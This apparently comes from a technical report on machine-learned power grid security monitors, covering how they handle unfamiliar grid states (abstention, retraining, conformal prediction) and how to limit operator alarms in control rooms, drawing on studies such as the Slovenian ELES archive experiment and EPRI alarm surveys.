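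On the example grid, a limit of two false alarms a day gives a recall of about 80 per cent and implies a cost ratio of 7 between a miss and a false alarm. If the company believes the true ratio is far higher, no threshold will satisfy both its operators and its customers. To reach 95 per cent recall within the same limit, it would need a monitor with a sensitivity of 4.1 instead of 3.29.

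## Handling grid states the monitor has not learned

Calibration and a well-chosen threshold help only if the grid's current states resemble those in the training data. When they do not, a monitor can give an insecure state a 99 per cent probability of being secure. No practical threshold would trigger an alert for that state, and a programme that simulates the riskiest-looking states first would leave it until last. The worst misses may therefore come from unfamiliar states. The monitor needs to be able to abstain on such states, that is, to give no estimate and refer them to full simulation or to a person.

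### How a grid becomes unfamiliar

Under covariate shift, the mix of grid states changes, for example because high demand becomes more common, but each state has the same outcome as before. Under concept shift, the same measurements correspond to a different outcome. For example, a flow of 900 megawatts may be secure on a corridor of three lines but insecure when one line is out for maintenance. A monitor that receives only the total flow cannot distinguish the two cases.

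Arowolo, Yang and Cremer (2026) explain in *Revisiting data-driven dynamic security assessment with a tabular foundation model* why concept shift is dangerous. The outcome of a fault depends on the grid's state beforehand and on the scenario, which includes the network's layout, the fault's location and duration, and the lines left in service afterwards. A model trained on one scenario learns only how the outcome depends on the state. If the scenario changes, that relationship can change too, which is concept shift. The model's error then has no upper limit, and finding the new boundary between secure and insecure states requires new examples or further assumptions.

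Operators regularly switch lines out of service for maintenance or to control flows. Bellizio, Cremer and Strbac (2022), in *Machine-learned security assessment for changing system topologies*, studied 42 such changes on a 68-node test grid and classed 17 as having a high impact on a learned monitor. Switching therefore often matters, but not often enough to justify having the monitor abstain after every change.

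In *LLaTSA*, Shen, Zhen and colleagues (2026) adapted a language model to predict how generators swing after a fault, then tested it on conditions that were not in its training data.

| Test | Share of unstable cases detected |
|---|---|
| Familiar grids and conditions | 96.2% |
| Familiar grids, higher share of wind power than in training | 94.1% |
| New 118-node grid, after further training on 20% of its data | 72.8% |
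| New 118-node grid, after further training on all its data | 93.7% |
| 39-node grid with new inverter-based solar plant, 20% of its data | 88.9% |
| 39-node grid with new inverter-based solar plant, all its data | 95.2% |

Adding more wind power of a familiar type did little harm to the model's performance, but moving to a new network made it much worse until the model had plenty of new data. On the 118-node grid with 20 per cent of the data, the model's predicted curves had 59 per cent less average error than an earlier model's, yet it detected fewer unstable cases (72.8 per cent against 76.0). Engineers should therefore judge an adapted monitor by the instabilities it misses rather than by how well its curves fit. The solar test was fairly easy because the model received 0.40 seconds of measurements after the fault ended, and the simulation stopped only 0.04 seconds later.

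*A Closer Look* (Foley and Al Kez, 2026) describes simulations in which rapid changes in the consumption of AI data centres destabilised a grid without any fault. A monitor that checks a list of short circuits and generator losses would not cover such an event. Operators also often lack real-time information about data centres' activity. Foley and Al Kez caution that their scenarios are representative and do not predict specific events. *Learning to Test* also lists data-centre loads, renewable generation and extreme weather as sources of new operating conditions.

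Bad data can make a familiar state look unfamiliar, or the reverse. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Certification of Neural Networks for Power System Transient Stability Assessment*, warn that small changes in the input can make a neural network's assessment wrong. Missing data are another problem. In the Slovenian study described below, the software enters a zero when a generator has no recorded output. The zero is correct for the power flow, but it doesn't show whether the generator is disconnected or running at zero output, and only a running generator adds inertia. In live use, a failed meter could produce the same zero.

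A monitor can have any of these problems and still be highly accurate on ordinary test data. *EvEMTBench* (2026), a benchmark for machine learning in grid protection, notes that such accuracy also doesn't reveal problems that arise when a model is moved to another network, operating condition or set of sensors.

### When the simulated labels are wrong

A familiar state can also have the wrong label. Cerar and colleagues simulated each fault for up to four seconds from its start. If the generators stayed together that long but separated on a later swing, the simulation recorded the grid as stable. The recorded critical clearing time (CCT) would then be too long. A state with a true CCT of 190 milliseconds might have a label of 210, and a monitor that reproduced this label would classify the state as secure at a limit of 200. Cerar and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, since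 that would have required longer simulations.

Abstention does not help here, because the monitor has plenty of similar cases, all with the same error. Referring the state to the same simulator with the same settings does not help either. A better check is to simulate a sample of states near the limit over a longer period. Arowolo and colleagues, for example, simulated ten seconds.

Labels also depend on how a study defines instability. Cerar and colleagues counted a case as unstable when the rotor angles of two generators differed by more than 180 degrees, while Arowolo and colleagues used 360 degrees. Engineers who combine databases from different studies may therefore give a monitor contradictory examples.

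### Estimating stability from past cases

Cerar and colleagues ran the most detailed test of abstention on operational data among the work covered here. They used 4,393 states that the Slovenian transmission operator, ELES, recorded roughly hourly between June 2024 and January 2025. They simulated up to 172 line faults for each state, which gave 322,823 records, each pairing one state with one fault. For comparison, they generated 21,783 states of a synthetic 39-node grid, with 1,044,797 records.

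Their monitor does not train a model in the usual sense. It looks up similar cases in an archive:

1. It keeps only archived states with exactly the same switching configuration as the present state. On the Slovenian data, this means that all 907 line-status indicators must match.
2. Among these, it selects up to 100 states with the most similar voltages, power flows and other measurements.
3. It groups their simulated results by fault location and by critical generator, the one that strays furthest from the others when the grid becomes unstable.
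4. It estimates the CCT as a weighted average within each group. A state at distance *d* has a weight proportional to e^(−*d*), so closer states count for more.

Suppose the archive has three matching cases for a fault, with critical clearing times (CCTs) of 180, 200 and 260 milliseconds at distances of 1, 1 and 2. Their weights are 0.37, 0.37 and 0.14, which give a weighted average of about 201 milliseconds. An engineer can open the three cases and see where the estimate came from.

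The monitor gives no estimate if the archive has no matching configuration or no case for that fault location. This rule protects against unfamiliar switching but not against other unfamiliar conditions. The monitor still gives an estimate at an extreme demand level if the switching matches, because the rule doesn't limit how far the current state can be from the archived one. Matching also doesn't take into account which generators are running. In a sample of matched pairs of states, 98.8 per cent had different sets of generators running. Critical clearing times for the same fault and critical generator differed by 21 milliseconds on average when the same generators were running and by 58 milliseconds when the sets differed, although other differences between the states may explain part of this gap.

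### How often the archive had an answer

Coverage is the share of records for which the monitor gives an estimate. It was 99.9996 per cent on the synthetic grid, where the switching never changed. On the Slovenian grid it was 73.47 per cent, and only 59.69 per cent of states had an estimate for every contingency. The archive contained 1,785 switching configurations, of which 1,049 occurred only once.

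Even this coverage was too optimistic, because the monitor could use states recorded after the one it was assessing, which a control room would not have. The table shows the results when Cerar and colleagues restricted the archive to earlier states.

| Archived states the monitor could use | Coverage of Slovenian records |
|---|---|
| Any other state | 73.47% |
| Earlier states only | 56.34% |
| No state within 3 hours before or after | 41.14% |
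| No state within 24 hours before or after | 8.37% |

Using only earlier states raised the average error by 10 per cent, from 48 to 53 milliseconds, on the records that still had an estimate. The main drawback was therefore that fewer records had one. But excluding states within three hours raised the error by 77 per cent, because much of the monitor's accuracy came from finding nearly the same state an hour or two away.

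Continuous updating is essential because grid configurations seldom return. Those that occurred more than once typically lasted about three hours. When Cerar and colleagues froze the archive at various dates, at most 2.84 per cent of later states matched a configuration in it.

The matching rule may also be too strict. All the line indicators that varied belonged to neighbouring countries' grids, so switching a line abroad could make the Slovenian monitor abstain. In three samples of 300 states, removing the rule lowered the average error on records that had an estimate with or without it, but raised the largest error by 4.5 to 22 per cent. Adding generator status to the rule made it too strict, because fewer than 3 per cent of states then had an earlier match. A rule that ignores distant lines but still abstains after important local changes would probably work better, though the study did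 not test one.

### What abstention costs in simulations

Cerar and colleagues then used the monitor to select states for simulation. They simulated any state whose lowest estimated CCT was below 200 milliseconds or that had no estimate for at least one contingency. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published figures.

| | Slovenian grid | Synthetic grid |
|---|---|---|
| States with a simulated CCT below 200 ms | 62.37% | 27.12% |
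| Share of these that the monitor referred (recall) | 97.52% | 94.47% |
| Share of all states referred | 81.27% | 27.49% |
| Share of referred states that were below 200 ms | 75% | 93% |
| Share of unreferred states that were below 200 ms | 8% | 2% |

Recall was higher on the Slovenian grid than on the synthetic one, but the monitor also sent far more states to simulation. It sent 81.27 per cent of them, and choosing that many at random would catch the same share of the insecure states on average. The monitor therefore added only about 16 percentage points, compared with 67 on the synthetic grid. Recall here also counts every abstention as a detection, so a monitor that never gave an estimate would score 100 per cent.

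The high referral load is partly due to the 200-millisecond limit, which came from earlier research. Even a perfect monitor would have had to refer the 62.37 per cent of Slovenian states that fell below it. The real grid may still have been secure most of the time, because its protection may clear faults in much less than 200 milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds, a limit that every state met, the monitor still referred 40.31 per cent of states, all because of missing estimates.

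The last row matters most for an operator. Despite the monitor's high recall, about 68 of the roughly 820 Slovenian states it passed as secure, or one in 12, were below the limit. The error rate might be higher in live use, where the monitor could not use later states as it did for these figures.

Gradient boosting, the technique behind XGBoost, did about as well as the archive method. When Cerar and colleagues set it to refer the same number of states for simulation, its recall was 96.42 per cent, against 96.82 per cent for the archive method in that comparison. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance, so abstaining had no clear advantage in catching insecure states for the same amount of simulation. The archive method does provide a record of similar cases and a clear sign when there are none, but the study did not test whether operators benefit from either.

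These results cover seven months in one country. They exclude every state for which the simulation failed, sometimes because of unexpected switching, so the archive may contain fewer unusual configurations than the control room encountered.

### Why no confidence signal worked best on both grids

A monitor could also abstain when it has a match but the estimate looks doubtful. It would need a signal that correlates with the size of the error. Cerar and colleagues tested seven such signals. For each one, they withheld up to half of the estimates, starting with the least trustworthy by that signal, and measured how the average error changed. A score of 1 means the signal did no better than withholding estimates at random, and lower scores are better.

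| Signal | Synthetic grid | Slovenian grid |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of CCTs among the retrieved cases | 0.765 | 0.882 |
| Number of retrieved cases | 0.905 | 0.926 |
| Distance to the nearest case | 1.034 | 0.814 |

Distance was the best signal on the Slovenian grid but slightly worse than no signal on the synthetic one, plausibly because the two archives have different gaps. The synthetic grid's archive has so many states that a close match is nearly always available, and errors depend more on whether the similar cases agree. On the Slovenian grid, a short distance probably means that the archive has a state from an hour earlier, which makes the estimate much more reliable.

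Similar measurements were also less closely tied to similar outcomes on the Slovenian grid than on the synthetic one. For a given fault and critical generator, the rank correlation between the distance separating two cases' measurements and the difference in their critical clearing times (CCTs) was 0.84 on the synthetic grid and 0.14 on the Slovenian one. The spread of CCTs was informative on both grids, but calculating it requires at least two cases, and some Slovenian estimates used only one. Engineers therefore have to test any confidence signal on their own grid and retest it after the archive changes.

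Other designs estimate confidence separately for each case. For example, *A Generic Scene-Dependent Credibility Evaluation Framework for Machine Learning-based Transient Stability Assessment* (2025) calculates an upper bound on the variance of a model's error and uses it to score the result's credibility. Such a score would need the same test.

### Retraining after a change

Instead of abstaining, engineers can try to teach the monitor the new grid. Bellizio and colleagues describe three approaches:

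- **Train on many switching configurations from the start.** This works for expected changes, but a grid with only 50 switchable lines has about a million billion possible configurations.
- **Retrain at fixed intervals, such as every hour or day.** This can waste computing time when nothing has changed and produce too few examples when something has.
- **Retrain when a trigger shows that the model may be out of date.** The trigger can be any change in switching, a drop in accuracy or low confidence.

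Their own method is triggered by how much a switching change alters the measurements most closely related to stability. It then reuses old cases that are still relevant and simulates new ones only to fill the gaps. On the 68-node grid, this improved accuracy by around 10 per cent and needed up to 85 per cent less new data. On a grid like Slovenia's, where a configuration may last only a few hours, the simulations and retraining would have to finish within minutes to be of much use.

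Arowolo and colleagues avoid retraining by using a model that another team trained on 100 million artificial data sets and that takes labelled examples as part of its input. When a new contingency appears, engineers simulate a few cases and add them to the input. Arowolo and colleagues tested the model on 22 faults on the 68-node grid and measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of secure states and the share of insecure states that it classified correctly.

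With ten new simulated examples, the model reached a balanced accuracy of 87 per cent on a new contingency, usually at a location where it had already been trained on another fault. Balanced accuracy was 80 per cent when the location was also new. The model caught 84 per cent of insecure states in the first case and 78 per cent in the second. These are good results from ten simulations, but the model would still miss many instabilities.

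Insecure states are harder to detect when they are rare. In one contingency from the model's training data, only 1 per cent of states were insecure. The model detected 59 per cent of these, compared with 3 per cent for an older method. If such a contingency were new, a random sample of ten states would contain no insecure ones about 90 per cent of the time. Engineers should therefore choose stressed states for at least some of the new simulations.

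### Using several models

An ensemble is a group of models trained on different samples of the data or with different methods. If nine of ten models classify a grid state as secure and the tenth as insecure, the monitor can refer the state to simulation. Bellizio and colleagues cite earlier work that used ensembles to detect risky states and to handle missing measurements.

Disagreement among the models in an ensemble is a useful reason for the monitor to abstain, but agreement is weak evidence that the training data covered the current grid state. If all the models were trained on simulations with the same line in service, they may all make the same mistake when that line is out. They will also all reproduce any errors in the simulated labels. An ensemble should therefore supplement a direct check of the switching configuration.

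### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to the output of almost any model. Alcántara and Chatzivasileiadis (2026), in *Trustworthiness Layer for Foundation Models in Power Systems*, describe the usual version. Engineers set aside *M* labelled states that the model has not seen and calculate the error for each one:

error = |true value − estimate|.

They sort the errors from smallest to largest and choose an allowed failure rate, α. The margin *q* is the error at position (*M* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, in the sorted list. With 99 states and α = 0.1, that is the 90th smallest error. If it is 40 milliseconds, a CCT estimate of 230 milliseconds becomes a range from 190 to 270. The lower end is below the 200-millisecond limit, so a cautious monitor would refer the state even though the estimate is above the limit.

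The range is guaranteed to contain the true value at least 90 per cent of the time. This guarantee holds for any model, although a bad model will have very wide ranges. But it requires the new state and the calibration states to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Random draws from the same unchanging population meet this condition.

#### Rare dangers

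The guarantee holds on average over all states and does not apply separately to the insecure ones. In the first section's example, 120 of 10,000 states were insecure. Ranges that fail for 10 per cent of states would fail for 1,000 of them, which could include all 120 insecure states.

Engineers can calibrate on insecure states alone, but a 99 per cent guarantee then requires at least 99 of them. If 1 per cent of states are insecure, engineers would need to simulate about 9,900 randomly chosen states to find that many.

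Alcántara and Chatzivasileiadis calibrated a power-flow model separately for each line and for each number of simultaneous outages, with a target of 90 per cent. They trained one version on single outages only and tested how many overloaded lines it detected.

| Simultaneous outages | 24-node grid, before calibration | 24-node grid, after calibration | 118-node grid, after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
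| 1 | 46% | 94% | 94% |
| 2 | 27% | 73% | 93% |
| 3 | 24% | 58% | 91% |
| 4 | 22% | 52% | 91% |
| 5 | 14% | 43% | 91% |

Calibration helped in every case, but on the smaller grid the model still missed more than half of the overloads after five outages. The guarantee may still have held, because the calibration data included outages of different sizes, and the ranges could have contained 90 per cent of all line loadings while missing many of the dangerous ones. On the larger grid, recall stayed above 90 per cent, but only about a fifth of the flagged lines were overloaded.

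Training on all five outage levels worked much better on the small grid, with 97 per cent recall and 63 per cent precision after calibration. Conformal prediction is a poor substitute for relevant training data. These results concern overloaded lines, not stability after a fault. *Conformalized Prediction of Post-Fault Voltage Trajectories* (Mollaali and colleagues, 2024) applies conformal prediction to dynamic stability data, and Cerar and colleagues suggest it as a next step for CCT estimates.

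#### How grid change breaks the guarantee

Suppose engineers calibrate the margin at 40 milliseconds, and a line outage then raises the model's typical error to 100 milliseconds. The monitor will keep showing ranges of plus or minus 40 milliseconds, with no sign in its output that they now contain the true value much less often than 90 per cent of the time.

Operators can also change the data the monitor receives by acting on its alerts. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that changing the safety margin of automatic controllers changes how they behave, which can change the distribution of future errors and invalidate the conformal guarantee. A grid monitor could have the same problem if its alerts led operators to redispatch into states that were rare in the calibration data.

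One remedy is to give more weight to calibration states that resemble present conditions, as *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) does. This can correct for a change in the mix of states, such as more windy days. It does not work when a line has been switched and the same measurements now lead to a different outcome, or when no calibration states resemble present conditions. In those cases, engineers need new simulations, and the monitor should abstain until they are available.

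### What to do when there is no estimate

Operators tend to take the absence of an alert as a sign that the grid is secure. In the experiments with students described earlier, people relied almost completely on a green light that was usually right. If a missing estimate produces no message, or leaves an old green light on the screen, operators will probably assume that the grid is secure just when the monitor is least able to assess it.

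A monitor therefore needs three results, with a strict order between them:

1. **Insecure** if any contingency has a current result below the limit.
2. **Not assessed** if no contingency is known to be insecure but at least one has no valid, current result.
3. **Secure** only if every contingency on the list has a valid, current result above the limit.

Under this rule, a state with 99 secure contingencies and one missing estimate is "not assessed". Each result also needs an expiry time, so that a frozen data feed or a stopped program cannot leave the display showing "secure".

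Most cases should go to a simulator first, without involving the operator. The workload can be manageable. With only earlier states available, the Slovenian archive would have lacked estimates for about 32 contingencies per state. One simulation is enough to check whether the grid survives a 200-millisecond fault, while finding the critical clearing time to the nearest 10 milliseconds takes about eight, because the search repeatedly halves the range. If each simulation takes a minute, 32 single checks would take about half an hour on one processor or four minutes on eight. The simulator should start with the contingencies that are most likely or would do the most damage.

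ELES's simulation campaign attempted 5,136 states, and 707 (14 per cent) ended in errors. The causes included mismatched names, calculations that found no solution and unexpected switching. Because simulations can fail, the procedure needs a deadline and someone to take over when the deadline passes.

| Situation | Who or what receives the case | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Some contingencies have no estimate | Simulator | Run those contingencies and update the result |
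| The simulator finds an insecure contingency | Operator | Send an alert, as for any other insecure state |
| The simulation fails or misses its deadline | Operator and on-call stability engineer | Operator applies stricter preset limits while the engineer investigates |
| Measurements are missing or contradict each other | Staff responsible for grid data | Correct the data before running a simulation |
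| The monitor has stopped | Staff responsible for the software, and the operator | Return to the procedure used without the monitor |
| A fault has just occurred and only seconds remain | Automatic protection | Act on its own settings, without waiting for the monitor |

The stricter limits must be set in advance. They could be the static limits that many operators used before they had real-time stability assessment. The operator might also postpone planned switching or reduce transfers until a result arrives. Because the operator can take these steps, a missed deadline should trigger an alert, while a simulation still within its deadline needs only a visible status.

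Engineers can prevent many of these cases. They usually know about maintenance outages in advance and can simulate the new configuration before anybody opens a breaker. Cerar and colleagues likewise suggest using gaps in the archive to choose new simulations. Each completed referral should also go into the archive, so that the monitor can assess the configuration if it is still in use an hour later.

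Performance reports should count "not assessed" as a separate outcome, because counting it as secure hides possible misses and counting it as an alert inflates recall. A company should report the share of states with a complete assessment, the share referred, and the monitor's errors on the states it assessed. Regular field tests can then show whether these figures worsen as the grid changes.

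## Limiting the number of alerts

A learned monitor sends its alerts to operators who already receive messages about breakers, overloaded lines, voltages and faulty communication links. Every message takes some of their attention, so the number of alerts a monitor can usefully add depends on how many other alarms they receive. At a recall of 95 per cent, the example monitor from the earlier sections raises about 17 alerts a day. Operators could manage that many if they received few other alarms, but in most control rooms they receive more than a few.

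### Industrial targets and where they come from

The best-known limits are in EEMUA 191, the guide for industrial plants mentioned earlier. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) summarises its ratings and adds two of its own to fill gaps, one for 2 to 5 alarms in steady operation and one for 10 to 20 after an upset.

| Alarms in 10 minutes | In steady operation (average) | After a major upset |
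|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Very likely acceptable | Should be manageable |
| 1–2 | Manageable | Should be manageable |
| 2–5 | Possibly too demanding | Should be manageable |
| 5–10 | Probably too demanding | Should be manageable |
| 10–20 | Very likely unacceptable | Possibly hard to cope with |
| 20–100 | Very likely unacceptable | Hard to cope with |
| Over 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Excessive; operators likely to stop using the system |

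The limit for steady operation dates from the 1990s, when Bransby and Jenkinson surveyed chemical and power plants for HSE (*Alarming performance*, 1998). According to *White paper makes sense of alarm system performance KPIs* (2018), they considered one alarm per 10 minutes very likely to be acceptable. Standards committees later turned this into a daily figure of about 150 alarms in the 2009 edition of ISA-18.2 and about 144 in the 2014 edition of IEC 62682. The 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 dropped the daily figure. Lieven Dubois, who co-wrote the white paper, argues that the time between alarms matters more than the daily total, because an operator has to read each message, decide what to do and act. For example, 144 alarms are acceptable if they are spread over the day but not if they all arrive within an hour.

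These targets have little experimental basis. *Alarm management by numbers*, from the control-system supplier Emerson, attributes them largely to the practical experience of the companies on the committees. It gives 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term.

The limit after an upset has better support. In an earlier study, Reising and two colleagues used video of simulator training to time operators as they dealt with upsets, and estimated that each alarm took about 49 seconds. If operators should be busy no more than 80 per cent of the time, they can handle about one alarm a minute, or 10 in 10 minutes.

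Reising and Montgomery compared alarm rates at 37 operator consoles in refineries and petrochemical plants with the guide's limits. About a third met the limit for steady operation. None stayed below 10 alarms in every 10-minute period, and 24 had at least one period with more than 100. The companies mostly submitted data from their better consoles, so typical performance was probably worse.

A count of alarms doesn't account for how long each one takes to check, and an alert from a learned monitor could take much longer than 49 seconds. If a check takes five minutes, two alerts fill the operator's 10 minutes. Repeated alerts can also reach the limit. If the monitor assesses the grid every five minutes and sends a new alert each time it finds the same insecure state, it sends 12 an hour, the most an operator can manage even with no other alarms.

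### Alarm counts in power control rooms

Engineers disagreed in 1985 about whether power control centres had too many alarms, so an IEEE working group surveyed the centres' operators. *Survey on excessive alarms* (Prince, Wollenberg and Bertagnolli, 1989) reports that most respondents said their operators had too many alarms, particularly in emergencies. Their most common proposal was to sort alarms by category and priority.

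The problem was still there 30 years later. EPRI, a research institute for the American power industry, ran workshops, surveys and site visits on the subject from 2014 to 2016. Bhatt, Patel and colleagues (2017) report the findings in *Improvements in Transmission Control Center Alarm Management Practices*, along with six months of data from one switching desk at the power company FirstEnergy. The desk received 275,565 alarms in 181 days, or about 1,520 a day. Bhatt and colleagues give the average as 786, perhaps because they left out messages that a value had returned to normal, which made up almost half the total. Even the quietest day had 170 alarms, more than the 150 they cite from the standards as acceptable.

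The desk was in an alarm flood 26 per cent of the time, or more than six hours a day. Bhatt and colleagues defined a flood as 10 or more alarms in 10 minutes. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, uses a similar threshold and considers a flood over when the rate falls below five alarms in 10 minutes. Two sources, a device at one substation and a transformer alarm, produced about a fifth of all the desk's alarms.

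Seventeen more alerts would have raised the desk's total by only about 1 per cent. The greater danger is that operators would overlook them among the other 1,500 messages or ignore them out of habit. HPOG's *Alarm handling* describes an Australian gas plant where operators routinely ignored alarms, which came 300 to 400 times a day. Explosions there killed two people in 1998. A company should therefore clean up its existing alarms before it adds a machine-learning monitor. EPRI recommends sorting messages into three streams: alarms that need action within about 30 minutes, status information for the operator, and equipment data that goes straight to maintenance staff.

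### Deadbands and delays

An alert can switch on and off repeatedly when a measurement hovers around its limit. A deadband prevents this by using different limits for starting and clearing the alert. Suppose a monitor raises an alert when the critical clearing time (CCT) is below 150 milliseconds, and successive estimates are 152, 148, 151, 149, 152 and 147. The operator gets three alerts without a deadband, but only one if the alert stays on until the CCT rises above 160 milliseconds.

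The drawback is that the alert can stay on after the grid is secure again, as it would if redispatch raised the CCT to 155. The operator may then pay for more redispatch than necessary. ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) notes that deadbands and delays can both make an alarm's state differ from the actual condition.

Holding back an alarm until its condition has lasted for a set time can greatly reduce the number of messages. In *Keeping Up with the Landscape*, Hemmati, Custer and colleagues (2023) studied the control centre for the local distribution network of OG&E, an Oklahoma power company. Voltage regulators produced 93 per cent of the alarms logged in January 2023, more than a million in all. Most switched on and off so quickly that they never appeared on the operators' screens, and the company planned to filter them out with a short delay.

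Designers should set the delay before an alert according to how much time the operator has left to act. A delay of a few seconds matters little when a danger develops slowly, but it may use up all of that time when the danger develops quickly.

### Waiting for repeated flags

A monitor can also alert the operator only after several assessments in a row flag the state as insecure. If the example monitor has a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and its errors are independent, the chance of three false flags in a row is 0.05³, or 0.0125 per cent. The operator would get about one false alarm a month instead of 14 a day.

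The errors are not independent, because the grid changes little in five minutes. A monitor that misjudges the grid's state at 14:00 will probably misjudge it again at 14:05. The table compares independent errors with a case in which each false flag has an assumed 80 per cent chance of being followed by another.

| Per day | Independent errors | 80% chance of a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| False flags | 14.3 | 14.3 |
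| Separate runs of false flags | 13.5 | 2.9 |
| Runs of three or more false flags | 0.03 | 1.8 |

In the second case, most of the improvement comes from sending one alert per run instead of one per flag. This reduces false alarms from 14.3 to 2.9 a day without any delay. Waiting for the third flag removes only one more false alarm a day and delays every justified alert by 10 minutes.

In an earlier example, a corridor would become insecure in 20 minutes and the remedy took 10, so the operator had 10 minutes to respond. The 10-minute wait for three flags would use up all of that time. Waiting also lowers recall, because the monitor never reports an insecure spell that is too short to produce three flags. In a longer spell, the monitor flags all of the first three assessments only 86 per cent of the time (0.95³, if misses are independent), and otherwise it reports the danger even later.

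After the first flag, it would often be better to run a full simulation of the flagged contingency than to wait for more flags. The simulation could take about a minute and provides new evidence, whereas the second and third flags mostly repeat the first. Waiting makes more sense when the input is noisy, as with estimates of oscillation damping.

### Grouping and suppression

A single event can set off many alarms. Prince and colleagues proposed giving operators one alarm per event, and Dubois recommends much the same for industrial plants. For a learned monitor, this means combining alerts for contingencies with the same cause. If heavy flow on a northern corridor makes 12 line faults dangerous, the operator needs one alert about the corridor because one redispatch deals with all 12.

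Grouping alerts can hide a second problem, such as a generator in the south becoming unstable while the northern alert is active. The monitor should raise a new alert instead of adding to the existing group when a contingency needs a different remedy, or when the time left to act becomes much shorter.

Suppression hides alarms that are only consequences of another alarm. If a substation loses its supply, the control system can report the loss and hide the resulting low-voltage alarms. Suppression is particularly useful in nuclear plants, where a shutdown often triggers hundreds of alarms in the first several minutes, according to EPRI's *Alarm Processing Methods* (2003). For power grids, Kirschen and Wollenberg's *Intelligent alarm processing in power systems* reviews expert systems built to give operators a clearer description of a disturbance.

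Suppressing alerts depends on assumptions about cause, which can be wrong. A low voltage may look like a consequence of the lost supply but actually come from a second fault. The system also needs information about what the operators had planned. Kelly (2024), in *Global Power System Transformation Research Topic 3*, describes this difficulty at AEMO, which operates Australia's main electricity system. An open breaker may be part of scheduled maintenance or the first sign of trouble, and the alarm may look the same in both cases. Kelly's team therefore added the outage schedule to the data. A learned monitor could use the same schedule to explain alerts but not to suppress them, because a planned outage can still make the grid insecure.

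### Priority levels

Priorities help operators decide which alarms to deal with first, although they do not reduce the number of alarms. They no longer help when too many alarms have the same priority. Before an explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, most of the 2,040 alarms had high priority, although many were only informative, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. Operators missed information that could have prevented the explosion.

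Bhatt and colleagues give targets of 5 per cent of alarms at the highest priority, 15 per cent at the second and 80 per cent at the third. With 150 alarms a day, that allows seven or eight at the highest priority and about 22 at the second. If all 17 of the example monitor's alerts had the highest priority, they would be more than double the number allowed, and most of them would be false. Designers could reserve the highest priority for alerts that a simulation has confirmed or that leave very little time to act, and give the rest the second priority.

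Engineers at OG&E reviewed every message from reclosers, which are switches that cut off a faulty line and then try to reconnect it. They gave each message a priority from 1 to 8. Only the top three levels would appear on the alarm screen, and the rest would go to a second screen for operators to read when they had time. The two types of recloser had 57 and 45 data points, but only 9 types of message remained as alarms. Based on the log for January 2023, the new priorities would have cut that month's recloser alarms from 18,652 to 1,492, or 48 a day.

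Hemmati and colleagues calculated these reductions from old logs, before the company started using the new screens, so the figures do not show whether operators responded better. Some of the remaining messages allow a full day for a response, so by EPRI's 30-minute standard they are more like tasks than alarms.

### Whether fewer alarms help operators

Experiments have not consistently shown that reducing the number of alarms helps operators. Stanton, Harrison and colleagues, in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, review two studies from the 1980s in which it did not. In one, a logic scheme removed 80 per cent of the alarms and colours marked the rest by importance. Operators took more control actions and needed longer to bring the situation under control. The researchers suggested that this might reflect better diagnosis. In the other, a similar system brought no improvement. One explanation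 is that operators use apparently redundant alarms to follow what is happening, and have to look for that information elsewhere once those alarms are removed.

Stanton and colleagues then ran an experiment with 45 people, none of them control-room staff. Participants sorted messages into targets and non-targets while comparing rotated shapes as a second task. A message arrived every one, four or eight seconds, and targets made up 2, 6 or 10 per cent of the messages. Participants detected targets less well at one message a second than at the two slower rates. The share of targets made no significant difference.

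This suggests that operators can find a few important alarms among many irrelevant ones if the messages come slowly enough. But each combination of rate and share had only five participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Even its slowest rate was 75 messages in 10 minutes, far above the industrial limits. Participants also only had to recognise targets, not judge whether an alarm was true, so the experiment did not test the cry-wolf effect.

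*An experimental investigation of the effects of alarm processing and display*, a simulator study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, tested six two-person crews of professional nuclear operators. Each crew completed 16 trials under eight combinations of alarm reduction, prioritisation and display. The researchers saw no deficient performance under any combination. Trained crews can apparently cope with quite different alarm systems, but a study of only six crews is weak evidence that the differences do not matter.

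Chemical Processing's *How Good Are Techniques For Handling Abnormal Situations?* describes a more recent test in which 11 working operators from a Canadian ethylene plant each dealt with four simulated compressor failures. In each failure, a valve that appeared closed on the screen was actually open. Two of the runs produced about 250 alarms. The other two used alarms that adapted to the state of the plant and produced about five.

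Cutting the number of alarms by 98 per cent, to five, greatly reduced the workload operators reported, but the plant burned off about the same amount of gas. The researchers measured this gas from the first alarm until the operator found the faulty valve, so having fewer alarms apparently did not help operators find the valve much sooner. Automating the routine steps of the shutdown reduced both the workload and the gas burned. The benefit of fewer alarms may therefore depend on whether the remaining ones help operators locate the problem.

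Prioritisation has somewhat better support. In the formaldehyde-plant experiment described earlier, it reduced errors during an alarm flood. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, report that, among the same participants, those without priorities chose alarms by trial and error and took longer to react. But low-priority alarms still distract people if they appear on the same screen. In the hardest scenario, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, and none of them did so exclusively.

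### AI tools that summarise alarms

Machine learning can also help with the alarms a control room already has. Kelly's team worked with 8.8 million alarm records that AEMO collected over two months in 2023, or more than 140,000 a day. Most were notices about communications and computer systems rather than real alarms, and AEMO's software filters out many of these notices before operators see them.

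The team trained a small neural network to recognise which alarms belonged to an incident, using 3,271 records that operators or software had labelled. The prototype also measures how similar a new alarm is to past incidents, so that an operator can look up what happened before. The network classified about 93 per cent of 82 test records correctly. Only 16 of those records were incidents, so labelling every record "not an incident" would have been right for 80 per cent of them. The prototype ran on AEMO's systems but not in live operation.

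Kelly also found that some major incidents caused no large spike in alarms, including an event on 8 June 2023 that was more severe than the contingencies operators normally plan for. A tool that looks for unusual numbers of alarms would have missed that event, so a low alarm count is poor evidence that the grid is secure.

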